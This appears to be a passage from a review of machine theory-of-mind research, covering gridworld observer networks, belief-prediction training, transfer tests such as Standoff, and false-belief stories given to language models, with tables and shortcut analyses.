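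Aru and colleagues also point out that children develop theory of mind without practising the Sally-Anne test, whereas a network may train on thousands of episodes much like it. This objection applies less to the version of ToMnet that never encountered a swap in training, although its training mazes and actors were otherwise the same as those in the test. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) found that a small network did well in *Standoff* after training on the full range of tasks but had more trouble generalizing. Aru and colleagues recommend finding the part of a network that seems to represent another agent's mental state and removing it. If the network still succeeds, it probably did not need that part for the task.

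### Later observers

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) gave a similar test to a much simpler observer, based on a theory of how people make decisions from experience. It stores memories of situations, actions and outcomes, and recalls recent and frequent ones more easily. Leaving out a random term, the strength of a memory at time t is

A = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−0.5),

where the sum covers every earlier time t′ at which the observer had that experience. An experience from one step ago and four steps ago has a strength of ln(1 + 0.5), or about 0.41, while one from only four steps ago has a strength of about −0.69. The observer weights past outcomes by how likely it is to recall them.

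For the swap test, Nguyen and Gonzalez gave this observer the distance between the actor and its preferred object. Over many episodes, it learned how often actors returned to the object's original location after swaps at different distances. It then predicted that only swaps within two cells would affect where actors ended up. This prediction was broadly correct for two kinds of actor that had learned to find rewards. Nguyen and Gonzalez conclude that the observer can predict false beliefs, but their result also shows that an observer can produce the expected pattern by linking distance to how often actors return.

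The observer's mistakes with a third kind of actor, which moved at random, support this interpretation. These actors seldom went back to the old location, whether or not they could have seen the swap. The observer treated their failure to return as a sign that they had seen the swap, and wrongly predicted that even distant swaps would affect them. An observer that worked out what the actor could see would not have predicted an effect from a swap five cells away, because that swap was out of view.

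Nguyen and Gonzalez also asked 198 people to predict what actors would do in mazes without swaps. The participants' accuracy was not reliably related to their scores on questionnaires about false beliefs, perspective-taking and reasoning about what one person thinks another thinks. Each questionnaire had only four questions, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the argument that predicting an actor requires little reasoning about beliefs when nothing changes out of the actor's sight.

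In *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues call the existing swap test "simple to some extent" because it demands little memory. Their observer, ToMMY, stores moments from the actor's past episodes and searches for those relevant to the present. It can also retrieve selected moments from the current episode, whereas ToMnet compresses everything into its embeddings.

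The test takes place in three rooms, and the observer can see only the room that the actor is in. The actor starts in a room with keys, walks through a second room and finds a box in the third. The colour of the box determines which key the actor needs. While the actor is on its way back, the keys may trade places. When the actor re-enters the first room, the observer can see where the keys are now and must predict where the actor will go. To predict this well, the observer must remember the colour of the box and where the keys were at the start.

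This test improves on the original in two ways. The observer has to recover an earlier position, so it can't succeed just by ignoring distant changes. The researchers also compared its predictions with the actor's actual future positions, so it couldn't score well just by making the same wrong prediction with and without a swap. ToMMY was more accurate than ToMnet. In the examples the researchers examined, ToMMY gave extra weight to the moments when the actor was in the key room and the box room.

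Remembering the colour of the box would improve the observer's predictions even if it had forgotten where the keys used to be. We can't tell from the overall score how much of ToMMY's advantage came from remembering the colour and how much came from remembering the keys' locations. An observer could also pass the test by using the rule that the actor goes to where it last saw the right key.

*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, tested false-belief understanding less directly. Its network uses a summary of the actor's traits to adjust the part that makes the predictions. The researchers found that this allowed more efficient helping, but successful helping may only require noticing that the actor lacks some information, as with the infants who helped an adult find her toy.

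Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, instead gave their observer separate outputs for beliefs and desires. The actors are simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations, including places to eat. All the destinations are open, but an actor may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The destinations don't move, so the test has no swaps and distance does not determine what an actor believes.

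During training, the observer also receives the correct beliefs and desires. The part that predicts the actor's destination gets only the estimated beliefs, the estimated desires and a summary of the current route. Researchers can therefore change an estimated belief and see whether the predicted destination changes, which they can't easily do with ToMnet's embeddings.

Doering and colleagues did this halfway through each route. When they replaced the actor's desires with desires for another kind of place, the predicted probability of going to that kind of place rose by about 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Changing beliefs had much less effect. When they marked the actor's real destination as closed, the predicted probability of going there fell by an average of 1.5 points for familiar actors and 2.4 points for new ones. The 1.5-point fall is only borderline significant after accounting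 for the test episodes coming from just 15 actors.

They also trained a version without the belief output, and its accuracy in predicting destinations was within one percentage point of the full observer's. A separate estimate of the actors' beliefs added very little accuracy because the actors were wrong about only a few places at most, and their routes gave further clues to their destinations.

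## What changes when the observer is also trained to predict beliefs

In ToMnet's swap test, the network predicted only behaviour, so researchers could not directly check its predictions about where an actor believed an object was. Rabinowitz and colleagues then added an output for the actor's beliefs. Later studies tested whether training an observer to predict beliefs also improves its predictions of behaviour. In the most direct comparison, belief training improved behaviour prediction, usually by a few percentage points, but the improvement may have little to do with beliefs.

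### ToMnet's belief output

To train an observer directly on beliefs, researchers need examples of beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues got these by training the actors to report, at every step, where they estimated the four objects and the subgoal to be. For each object, a report gives the probability that it is in each of the maze's 121 cells and the probability that it is absent.

The actors learned to make these reports by comparing their estimates with the true locations, so a report is an actor's best guess from what it has seen. Suppose an actor saw a blue object earlier and reaches the subgoal with all four objects out of view. A swap has a probability of 0.1 and would leave the object in place about a quarter of the time, so a well-trained actor should give the old cell a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 92.5%, whether or not a swap has just happened.

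ToMnet saw only how the actors moved, and learned to predict their reports alongside their behaviour. For each object, its training penalty was

−Σₛ b(s) log b̂(s),

where b(s) is the probability that the actor's report gives to location s, and b̂(s) is ToMnet's prediction of that probability. The penalty is smallest when the prediction matches the report, even if the report is wrong about the world. An observer that always predicted the object's true location would incur a large penalty after an unseen swap.

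ToMnet predicted that swaps in view would change an actor's reported beliefs and that swaps out of view would mostly not change them. It also predicted that actors with larger windows would update their beliefs after more distant swaps. As with behaviour, the predicted effect faded gradually with distance, and a version trained without swaps gave similar results.

The belief output also covers beliefs that an actor's movements may never reveal. An actor heading for a blue object may be wrong about where the pink one is, but it has no reason to go looking for the pink one. But the paper's summary measure again shows only how much a prediction changes after a swap, not whether the prediction is correct.

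Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this method will scale in its current form, because it requires access to the actors' beliefs. People get much less information than this about what others believe. They have some access to their own mental states, which might give them enough examples to learn from, but Rabinowitz and colleagues warn that this information may be biased and noisy.

The reports also don't drive the actors' behaviour. An actor's memory feeds one output that determines its next move and another that produces the report, so changing the report would not change the move. The memory might guide the actor with a rule simpler than a belief about the object, such as "turn left after the subgoal". ToMnet could then predict both the reports and the moves correctly even though the reported belief doesn't cause the moves.

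### An observer trained on its own beliefs

Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, tried training an observer to estimate others' beliefs by learning from its own. The observer uses a planner to search for targets in a gridworld. Because it has access to its own beliefs as it searches, it can record them with its movements as training examples. It then applies what it has learned to other actors, on the assumption that their beliefs in a similar task will resemble its own.

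Here the planner only supplies training examples, and a separate network makes the predictions. In simulation, by contrast, the observer runs its own planner as if it were in the other agent's place.

The actor moves through an 11×11 maze containing a target and three distractors. It knows the walls and its own position, but can see the target only within a 5×5 window. Its planner keeps a belief state for the target's location and chooses actions by simulating possible outcomes from that belief state. These beliefs therefore drive the actor's behaviour, unlike the reports in ToMnet's experiment.

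The belief state is easy to work out if every free cell is equally likely to contain the target at the start. In a maze with 100 free cells, each has a probability of 1%. If the actor's first view covers 25 of these and the target is not among them, the other 75 cells get about 1.3% each. If a step to the right reveals five more empty cells, the remaining 70 get about 1.4% each. Once the target comes into view, its cell gets 100%.

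Bianco and colleagues trained two versions of the observer's network. Both predict the target's location, the actor's next action and its next position, and the second also predicts the actor's belief state. Each version receives the maze, the positions of all four objects and up to five of the actor's past steps. A shared part of the network processes this input and passes the result to a separate output for each prediction.

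The belief output does not feed into the target prediction, so deleting it after training would not change which targets the network picks. Any benefit must come from how learning to predict beliefs changes the shared part of the network.

### How much the belief output helped

Bianco and colleagues trained both versions on 5 to 300 maps, with 30 episodes per map, and tested them on ten other maps. They repeated the training from 18 sets of starting weights. An earlier paper on the same experiments, Bianco and Ognibene (2022), *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, gives the full results. The table shows how often the network without a belief output identified the target, and how many percentage points the belief output added. Random guessing among the four objects would be right 25% of the time.

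| Training maps | All trials, without beliefs | Gain | Target hidden from actor, without beliefs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.5% | −2.3 | 38.6% | −1.1 |
| 10 | 65.5% | 0.3 | 48.8% | 3.8 |
| 15 | 66.9% | 0.7 | 51.1% | 7.1 |
| 20 | 67.5% | 1.3 | 54.2% | 2.8 |
| 25 | 67.6% | 1.9 | 51.6% | 5.6 |
| 30 | 67.8% | 1.7 | 53.2% | 3.0 |
| 60 | 69.3% | 1.2 | 54.4% | 4.9 |
| 120 | 70.5% | 1.0 | 55.1% | 4.3 |
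| 300 | 71.6% | 0.8 | 63.1% | −1.5 |

Training the observer to predict beliefs as well raised its accuracy over all trials by at most 1.89 points, a gain reached with 25 training maps. The gain was larger in trials where the actor could not see the target. In those trials, with 15 training maps, the network with a belief output was right 58.17% of the time, about 7 points more than the network without one (51.11%).

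That figure is the highest of nine noisy results. From 10 to 120 maps, the gain in the hidden-target trials averages about 4.5 points, which is probably a better estimate. With 300 maps, the network without a belief output did slightly better, though the difference is only borderline significant. The significance tests compare networks with different starting weights on the same ten maps, so they don't show how much the gain would vary across other mazes.

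The hidden-target trials in the table are also a special case: the actor could see all three distractors but not the target, so the right answer was always the one object out of its sight. An observer could find the target by assuming that if an actor shows no interest in the objects it can see, it wants the hidden one.

Bianco and colleagues next examined trials in which the actor had already ignored some distractors. When it had ignored all three, both networks identified the target at least 97% of the time. When it had ignored only one and the target was hidden, the network with the belief output was more accurate by 3.4 percentage points with 25 training maps and 6.6 with 120. The gain was larger with 120 maps partly because the network without the belief output did worse with more training. That network's results also varied widely depending on its starting weights.

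In the hardest trials, distractors were lined up with the actor's path to the target, so an actor heading for the target also seemed to be heading for them. The next table shows the gain from the belief output in these trials.

| Distractors in line | 25 maps, target visible | 25 maps, target hidden | 120 maps, target visible | 120 maps, target hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
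| 2 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 3.3 |

The largest gain in the study, 12.83 points, came when the actor could see the target. The largest gain with a hidden target was 11.22 points. This difference is well within the noise, but the gain was larger with a visible target in five of the six comparisons. That complicates the claim that predicting beliefs helps most when the actor doesn't know where its target is.

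When the target was hidden and two or three distractors were in line, both networks did worse than chance. The network with a belief output was right in 15% to 18% of these trials, and the other in 11% to 12%. They must usually have chosen one of the distractors, so even the network trained on beliefs did not reliably rule out objects that the actor would pass.

Bianco and colleagues also tested whether the gain carried over to actors unlike the observer. They weakened the actor's planner by cutting the number of futures it could simulate from 250 to as few as 5, without retraining the observer. Bianco and Ognibene report that actors limited to 25 simulations took up to four times as long to find the target. For these actors, the gain over all trials fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points with 25 training maps, and from 1.0 point to zero with 120.

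When the actor's speed changed, both networks predicted faster actors about as well as before, but were less accurate for slower ones. A slow actor may hardly move during the few steps that the network receives, which gives the network little information. After brief retraining on five maps with slow actors, the advantage of the belief output became clearer. Bianco and colleagues conclude that an observer need not closely resemble an actor to predict it, though all the actors searched for the same kind of target and used the same planning method.

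### Whether the gain comes from representing beliefs

The hidden-target condition, which Bianco and colleagues liken to a false-belief test, is closer to a test of ignorance. They describe no object that moves after the actor has seen it, so the actor has no definite belief about where the target is until it finds it, and its belief is correct from then on. An observer can therefore do well by tracking whether the actor knows where the target is.

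The belief state in this task is mostly a record of where the actor has looked. Until the actor finds the target, the cells it has seen have zero probability, and the probability is divided among the other cells. Learning to predict this map could help the network identify the target by teaching it which objects the actor has seen and rejected. But that only requires working out what the actor has seen, not attributing a false belief to it.

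Bianco and colleagues argue that their results support the view that infants pass false-belief tasks by attributing beliefs, and that the results could help in reassessing failed replications such as the one by Kampis and colleagues. The network did benefit from learning about beliefs with fairly little training. But it never had to predict an actor with a false belief, and it had exact belief states to learn from. The results don't show whether infants have anything like that to learn from.

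The gains with a visible target need another explanation. When the actor sees the target, its belief state puts all the probability on the target's cell. The belief output is then trained on the same answer as the target output, as Bianco and colleagues note. On these trials, the extra output may have helped by giving the network more practice at finding the target. Bianco and colleagues suggest instead that it helped the network discard distractors that the actor had seen before the target. Their comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

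They attribute the overall benefit to regularisation, which is anything in training that discourages a network from memorising quirks of its examples. A network that uses a shared part to solve two related tasks is more likely to learn features that are useful for both. This should help most with a moderate number of maps, because with very few the network can memorise the belief examples too, and with very many it needs less regularisation. The results over all trials follow this pattern, although some gains in the harder trials grew between 25 and 120 maps. Both versions already used other forms of regularisation, including penalties on large weights.

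An extra task unrelated to beliefs could also regularise the observer. To test this, researchers could replace the belief output with one that predicts a different map of the same size, using the same loss and weighting. The map could show each cell's distance from the actor, scaled so the values sum to 1. If this output improved target prediction as much as the belief output did, the benefit would not be specific to beliefs.

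If the belief output helped more, a further control could have the observer predict which cells the actor has seen. That would show whether the observer needs the belief state or only a record of seen cells. The two are almost the same until the actor finds the target, so the comparison would be more informative if the target sometimes moved after the actor had seen it. The belief state would then give the target's old location, which the record of seen cells would not include.

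Training a network to predict beliefs does not guarantee that it will predict them well. The observer that Doering and colleagues built correctly predicted 76.1% of the pedestrians' beliefs about which places were open. No pedestrian thought more than five of the 24 places were closed, so always predicting "open" would be right at least 79% of the time.

Doering and colleagues had given the rare mistaken beliefs more weight in training, which somewhat reduced overall accuracy. They therefore also report an F1 score for mistaken beliefs, which is high only if the observer finds most of them and raises few false alarms. An observer that always predicted "open" would score zero. Their observer's score fell from 40.4% early in training to 33.3% at the end, even as it became better at predicting destinations.

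Belief labels may not be necessary for predicting actions. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model for text-based tests that infers beliefs as hidden variables, without any examples of correct beliefs. It often predicted actions at least as well as methods that relied on belief labels or on feedback about beliefs. Its belief predictions were often among the best, though not on every test.

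### What access to others' knowledge is worth

In Bianco and colleagues' study, correct beliefs were available only during training. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) instead compares agents that always have correct information about others with agents that have to work it out. In its game, SymmToM, every agent is both an actor and an observer.

Three or four agents move around a board to collect pieces of information. They can see the whole board but hear only what agents in neighbouring cells say. An agent earns a reward for hearing a new piece or telling another agent a piece it lacks. Once it has every piece, it can collect a large reward at its own base, but it then forgets everything it learned from others. Knowing which agents have which pieces helps an agent choose whom to approach and what to tell them.

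The "oracle" agents received a correct record of which pieces each agent knew. Across 12 versions of the game, they earned 127% more on average than agents without this record. But the agents without the record also had no memory, so this comparison overstates the value of knowing what others know. Compared with the best learning agents in each version, most of which had some form of memory, the oracle agents earned about 43% more on average. They did better in 11 of the 12 versions, sometimes only slightly.

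In the remaining version, with three agents, six pieces and a 12×12 board, the oracle agents averaged 40 points and the best learning agents 61. A scripted routine also beat the oracle agents in every version with more pieces than agents. In this routine, agents went to the centre of the board and took turns reciting what they knew, without checking what the others already knew. The oracle agents had the relevant information but had not learned to use it fully, so their scores are not an upper limit on what an agent could achieve.

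Sclar and colleagues also built agents that kept their own record of who knew what. An agent updated this record from conversations it heard, and there were three ways of handling those it could see but not hear:

- A conservative agent assumed that nobody had learned anything.
- A greedy agent assumed that each speaker had chosen the piece that the fewest listeners knew.
- An estimating agent used a small network to learn how likely each piece was.

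The best agents with a separate record of others' knowledge scored 42% more on average than agents with a general-purpose memory, which suggests that such a record is useful. But fixed assumptions usually worked better than learned estimates. With three agents and nine pieces on a 6×6 board, the conservative and greedy agents, which used fixed assumptions, scored 33 and 34 points, while the estimating agents scored only 15. The gain therefore came mainly from a record whose structure and rules the researchers had supplied.

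Sclar and colleagues also tested a scene in which an agent had to choose a direction based on what two others had probably told each other out of its hearing. On the 6×6 board, the oracle agents never chose correctly, while the greedy agents chose correctly in 25% of trials. Sclar and colleagues caution that they had to hold the other agents still, which might affect how an agent behaves.

SymmToM mainly rewards tracking what other agents know. An agent either has a piece of information or lacks it, and never holds a false version of it. The oracle's advantage therefore shows the value of knowing what information others have, but not the value of knowing their false beliefs.

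## Whether the skill carries over to belief conditions not seen in training

Most of the network experiments so far tested networks in new mazes but kept the actors' belief conditions from training. A network trained on every way an actor can be right, wrong or ignorant might do well by storing a separate response for each.

Suppose there are two hidden items, and the actor may know where each one is, be ignorant of it or have a false belief about it, which makes nine combinations. A network trained on all nine could learn a separate link from events to predictions for each combination, and it would score as well as a network that works out where the actor thinks each item is. Researchers can tell the two networks apart by leaving a combination out of training and testing on it. The first network has learned no link for that combination, but the second can still work out the actor's beliefs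 from what the actor saw.

Success on the combination missing from training would be evidence that the network had not just learned a list of separate rules, but it could still be following the general rule that actors go where they last saw an item. Failure could occur because the training examples fit several rules equally well and the network learned one that gives wrong predictions in the new condition.

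### A competition for two treats

Michelson and colleagues built Standoff to measure this kind of transfer. It is a gridworld version of the experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. A player, the observer under test, faces an opponent across five boxes. A large treat and a small treat each go into a box and may later move to other boxes. The player sees every placement and every move, but an opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent starts closer to the boxes, so it wins any box that both want. The player should take the best treat that the opponent isn't heading for.

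One of the harder trials goes like this, with numbers added to the boxes:

1. The wall blocks the opponent's view while the large treat goes into box 2.
2. The wall disappears, and the small treat goes into box 4.
3. The wall returns, and the two treats trade places.
4. The opponent heads for box 4, where it saw the small treat.

Box 4 now holds the large treat. The player should therefore take the small one from box 2, even though the opponent doesn't know a large treat exists.

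An opponent is *informed* about a treat if it knows where the treat is. It is *uninformed* (ignorant, in the terms used here) if it never saw a treat of that size placed or moved, and *misinformed* (holding a false belief) if it saw the treat but missed a later move. The opponent in the example is uninformed about the large treat and misinformed about the small one.

Every opponent follows the same fixed rule: it goes for the large treat if it has seen it, for the small treat if it has seen only that one, and to the nearest box if it has seen neither. *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues) calls such opponents "puppets". Using a puppet gives every trial a single right answer, but a puppet is far more regular than an animal or a person, so a player that can predict it may not be able to predict anyone else.

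The trials differ in how many placements and moves the opponent sees, which treat moves first, and whether the treats swap with each other or move to empty boxes. These choices give 296 event orders, and varying the timings and boxes brings the total to 47,040 trials.

The design follows a protocol that Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli proposed in 2007, because they thought the original food competitions could not show that chimpanzees reason about mental states. In the first of three stages, an animal finds food alone. It then competes with a dominant animal that has seen everything, and reaches the last stage only if it learns to leave the better food to its rival. The last stage has at least eight new situations, in which food moves, disappears or changes places with other food, with or without the rival seeing it. An animal with no experience of these situations is unlikely to get all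 of them right by following a superficial rule.

The early stages check that the animal understands hidden food, barriers and rank, which it should have learned long before. A newly created network has no such background, so it has to learn everything about opponents from the same few stages.

### What a network learns from informed opponents

Michelson and colleagues tested a small convolutional LSTM, a network that processes five images of the grid one at a time, carries a memory from each to the next, and outputs a choice of box. It had no part designed for reasoning about others. After training, the networks scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial they had trained on, including when those trials covered every combination of beliefs. The researchers point out that such a network could have memorized rules for particular situations.

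In the transfer test, networks trained on all the trials without an opponent, plus trials with just one type of opponent. The trials without an opponent let a network practise following the treats through every sequence of moves. Networks that trained on only one group of these no-opponent trials usually did badly on the other groups, although the right answer was always the large treat. Some failures to transfer may therefore have nothing to do with beliefs.

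When networks trained only against fully informed opponents, the training resembled Penn and Povinelli's first two stages. These networks transferred poorly to every group of trials in which the opponent was uninformed or misinformed about either treat. More generally, networks did almost perfectly on new groups where the right choice was usually the same size of treat as in training, and badly on the rest.

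The simple rule of taking the small treat if there is an opponent, and the large one if there isn't, would produce this pattern after training with informed opponents. The table compares the rule's choices with the correct ones.

| Opponent | Where the opponent goes | Correct choice | Choice under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Large | Large |
| Informed about both treats | The large treat | Small | Small |
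| Has seen only the small treat, and knows where it is | The small treat | Large | Small |
| Thinks the large treat is in a box that is now empty | The empty box | Large | Small |
| Thinks the large treat is in the box that now holds the small one | The small treat | Large | Small |
| Has seen only the small treat, which has since traded places with the large one | The large treat | Small | Small |

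The top two rows are the training conditions, and both fit the simple rule. The same identifiability problem arises when an actor sees everything. The poor transfer therefore shows only that these networks didn't learn to represent beliefs when training didn't require it, not that they were unable to.

It also suggests that the networks didn't learn to track knowledge. A player could do fairly well by taking the large treat whenever the opponent doesn't know where it is, without considering where the opponent will go instead. This strategy fails only when the opponent reaches the large treat by accident, as in the last row. Such accidents make up 34.5% of the trials in which the opponent is uninformed about the large treat and misinformed about the small one, and at most 20% in any other group. The strategy would therefore be right about 65% of the time in that group and at least 80% of the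 time in every other. Most Standoff trials don't require a player to work out what the opponent falsely believes. Networks trained on other groups had the most trouble transferring to the group with the most accidents.

### Which part of the skill fails to transfer

When a network reads images and outputs only a choice of box, it is hard to tell where its reasoning went wrong. *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, by Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, therefore splits the player into modules. One set of modules works out which treats the player has seen, whether anything blocked its view, where it believes the treats are and which box it should choose. A matching set does the same for the opponent, and another module detects whether there is an opponent.

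With a hand-written rule in every module, the player was right on 100% of the trials. The researchers could then replace one module with a small neural network and leave the rest alone. They trained this network only on the player's final choice, so it never received a correct answer about what the opponent saw or believed. The trials fell into four sets:

- Solo trials have no opponent.
- Informed trials have an opponent that knows where both treats are.
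- Simple trials have an opponent that has never seen the large treat and sees no moves. It either goes to the small treat or, if it has seen neither, to a default box.
- Complex trials cover every other case, including all the false beliefs.

Each training set added one of these to the previous set. Michelson and colleagues included the simple trials because a player that has faced only informed opponents has no experience of how an uninformed one behaves.

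The modules that work out what the player itself has seen transferred well, even from solo trials. The module for what the opponent could see transferred worst. When it was trained without the complex trials, the player's accuracy on them was 40% to 52%, compared with 20% for guessing among five boxes. But the module for the opponent's beliefs did transfer to the complex trials after training on everything up to the simple ones. Given a correct record of what the opponent saw, a small network could learn from trials with ignorant opponents to work out what a mistaken opponent believed.

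This suggests that connecting the wall with what the opponent misses is harder than storing a location that differs from the real one. But the researchers had given the player a separate place to store the opponent's beliefs. A network without one would have to develop it during training, and the researchers didn't test how hard that is.

The module for the opponent's view has a simple task, which is to report whether the wall is there at each of five time steps. It probably fails to transfer because of the feedback it gets in training. On informed trials, it could report "the opponent can see" at every step and the player would still always choose correctly, because the opponent's belief matches reality. Simple trials do penalize that output, but only through the player's final choice, and the error passes back through several other modules first. Even with complex trials in the training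 set, one module never fully learned all four sets. Michelson and colleagues call it "perception-op", which seems to be their name for the opponent's-view module. If so, that module was hard to train as well as hard to transfer.

Indirect feedback may have hurt other modules too. The module for the player's own beliefs reached only 88% on new trials, although solo trials contain the same patterns of moves, and a problem with understanding others can't explain that shortfall.

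### Using one's own experience to predict others

The skill might carry over better if the player could apply what it learns about itself to its opponent. According to simulation theory, people understand others by using their own minds as a model. Western scrub-jays appear to do something similar. Jays that have stolen food from other birds are more likely to move their own food after a competitor has watched them hide it. Models without any theory of mind can also explain this behaviour, according to the 2022 paper on Standoff.

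Michelson and colleagues imitated simulation by giving matching modules the same weights. They trained these shared weights on both the player's and the opponent's side of the problem in one version, and only on the player's side in another. Neither version transferred consistently better than separate modules. The gain was marginal when the modules for choosing a box shared weights, or when all the modules did.

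An obvious obstacle is that the player always sees everything. It can learn from its own experience how to follow a treat, but it never misses a move. The researchers tried to supply the experience of missing moves by hiding random time steps from the player during training, eventually half of them. They did this five times for each trial and had another module combine the resulting beliefs. Compared with sharing alone, this improved the modules that detect treats but did not consistently help elsewhere.

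The networks were very small, mostly with one or two layers, and the ones that work out beliefs received all five time steps at once. Michelson and colleagues expect recurrent networks or transformers to reason better about sequences, but they did not test them. They also counted an opponent whose belief was true by accident as informed, which leaves out the case in which knowledge tracking fails and reality tracking succeeds.

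### New combinations of false beliefs

Another kind of transfer test keeps the type of false belief the same but changes the combination of beliefs. Doering and colleagues ran one with their simulated pedestrians, who may wrongly believe that some of 24 destinations are closed. During training, each pedestrian had one of eight sets of beliefs, and the researchers kept two other sets for testing.

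Once the whole route was visible, the observer that predicts destinations from explicit estimates of beliefs and desires was right 51.9% of the time on sets of beliefs not seen in training, compared with 55.6% on familiar sets. Three other networks scored between 41% and 44% on the new sets. One of these had also learned to estimate beliefs and desires, but didn't have to use the estimates to predict the destination.

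This result is better than Standoff's, but the test is easier in one respect. One of the two new sets only recombines places that some pedestrians had already believed closed during training. The other is more demanding because it includes two places that no pedestrian had believed closed during training, but the accuracy figures combine both sets.

It is also unclear whether the belief estimates are responsible. A version without them predicted destinations about as well on familiar sets, but Doering and colleagues don't report how it did on new sets, where separate beliefs should help most. The advantage over the network that can ignore its estimates may also be unstable. In a separate series of training runs, tested on familiar sets, that network was more accurate (25.3% versus 19.6%).

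### From beliefs to beliefs about beliefs

The most favourable report of transfer concerns the step from first-order to second-order questions. A first-order question asks where Ana thinks the apple is, and a second-order question asks where Ben thinks Ana thinks it is. Children usually manage first-order questions some time before second-order ones. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) asked whether a network that had learned first-order questions could answer second-order ones without further learning.

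They trained language models from scratch on more than a million short stories with first-order questions. The main model had about 370 million parameters, far more than the Standoff networks but few for a language model. In each story, four to six people enter a room at various times. Each moves an object to one of three or four containers, then leaves for good. The models learned to answer first-order questions almost perfectly. On second-order questions, which were not in the training data, they scored between 56% and 79%, compared with 25% or 33% for guessing. On third-order questions, they scored between 38% and 69%.

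Part of the contrast with Standoff comes from how the results are described. The module that transferred worst in Standoff still scored 2 to 2.6 times chance. Wang and Wang present second-order results of 1.7 to 3.1 times chance as evidence of successful generalization.

The stories also make the questions easier than they look. Suppose Ana moves the apple to the drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves it to the basket and leaves. Since nobody returns, Ana still believes the apple is where she put it. A model can answer every first-order question by finding the sentence about that character's own move, without working out who saw what.

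A second-order answer is always the belief of one of the two people in the question. If Ben was still in the room when Ana left, then Ben thinks that Ana thinks what she really does think. Otherwise, the answer is Ben's own belief. A model that ignored the second person and always gave the belief of the first person named would therefore often be right. Its expected accuracy is

1 − p(1 − 1/q), where p = m / (n(n − 1)).

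Here n is the number of people, q is the number of containers, m is the number of pairs in which one person was present when the other left, and p is the probability that the first person named saw the second leave. Even when the first person did see the second leave, their beliefs match by chance one time in q. With six people, nine such pairs and three containers, p is 0.3 and the expected accuracy is 80%. The table gives the figures for all the settings with three containers.

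| People | Pairs | Always the first person's belief | Always the second person's belief | Wang and Wang's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 77.8% | 55.6% | 78.7% |
| 5 | 7 | 76.7% | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 8 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 84.4% | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| 6 | 8 | 82.2% | 51.1% | 61.9% |
| 6 | 9 | 80.0% | 53.3% | 55.8% |

The model does better than both shortcuts only in the smallest setting, and only slightly. In the others, its accuracy lies between the two, as it might if the model sometimes gave one person's belief and sometimes the other's without working out which was correct. The same is true with four containers. Wang and Wang found that adding a fourth container hardly changed second-order accuracy, which is easier to explain if the model was choosing between two people's beliefs than if it was guessing among all the containers.

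Larger models did better, and those with 1.1 billion parameters scored above 80% on both second- and third-order questions. On second-order questions, a model that always gave the first person's belief would score between 70% and 84%, depending on the setting, so the largest models may have learned more than this shortcut in at least some settings. To find out, researchers could leave out questions where both people have the same belief and score the rest separately by whether the first person saw the second one leave. A model using only the shortcut would get every question right in one group and none in the other.

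## False-belief tests given to language models

Wang and Wang trained their models from scratch, so they knew which stories were in the training data. Most large language models learn from much of the public internet, which includes the Sally-Anne test and decades of commentary on it. If one of these models passes the test, it may have inferred what the character believes, or it may have recognised the kind of story.

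### How the test changes in text

Children taking a false-belief test watch Sally leave the room, but a language model reads an account of the scene. The account includes an object being moved while the character is away, so the model, as observer, has the full picture and only the character, as actor, has a limited view. The model has to work out from the wording who saw what, and then complete a sentence or answer a question.

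Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used stories like this one. David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back and wants to serve it. The story breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible next words:

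log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

The log odds are positive if the model assigns a higher probability to "garage". David's drink is irrelevant to the plot, but including it means the story mentions each place twice. The researchers also varied which place came first and which came last.

In their true-belief version, David is there when Marta moves the wine. They had no ignorance version, but one is easy to write.

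| Version | What David sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | He puts the wine in the garage and is out when Marta moves it to the fridge | Garage |
| True belief | He puts the wine in the garage and watches Marta move it to the fridge | Fridge |
| Ignorance | He is out when Marta puts the wine in the garage, and still out when she moves it to the fridge | No preference |

As in the three-box tests, the ignorance version detects a model that just names the place an object has left whenever somebody is away. The true-belief version detects a different shortcut. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) give an example in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens, but it would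 then wrongly give the same answer if Anne had watched Sally move the fork.

### Standard stories and altered ones

Early results were mixed. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 answered 93% of false-belief tasks correctly, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes his 2024 evaluation, in which GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written tasks as six-year-olds do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman slightly changed standard stories so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often failed to account for such changes.

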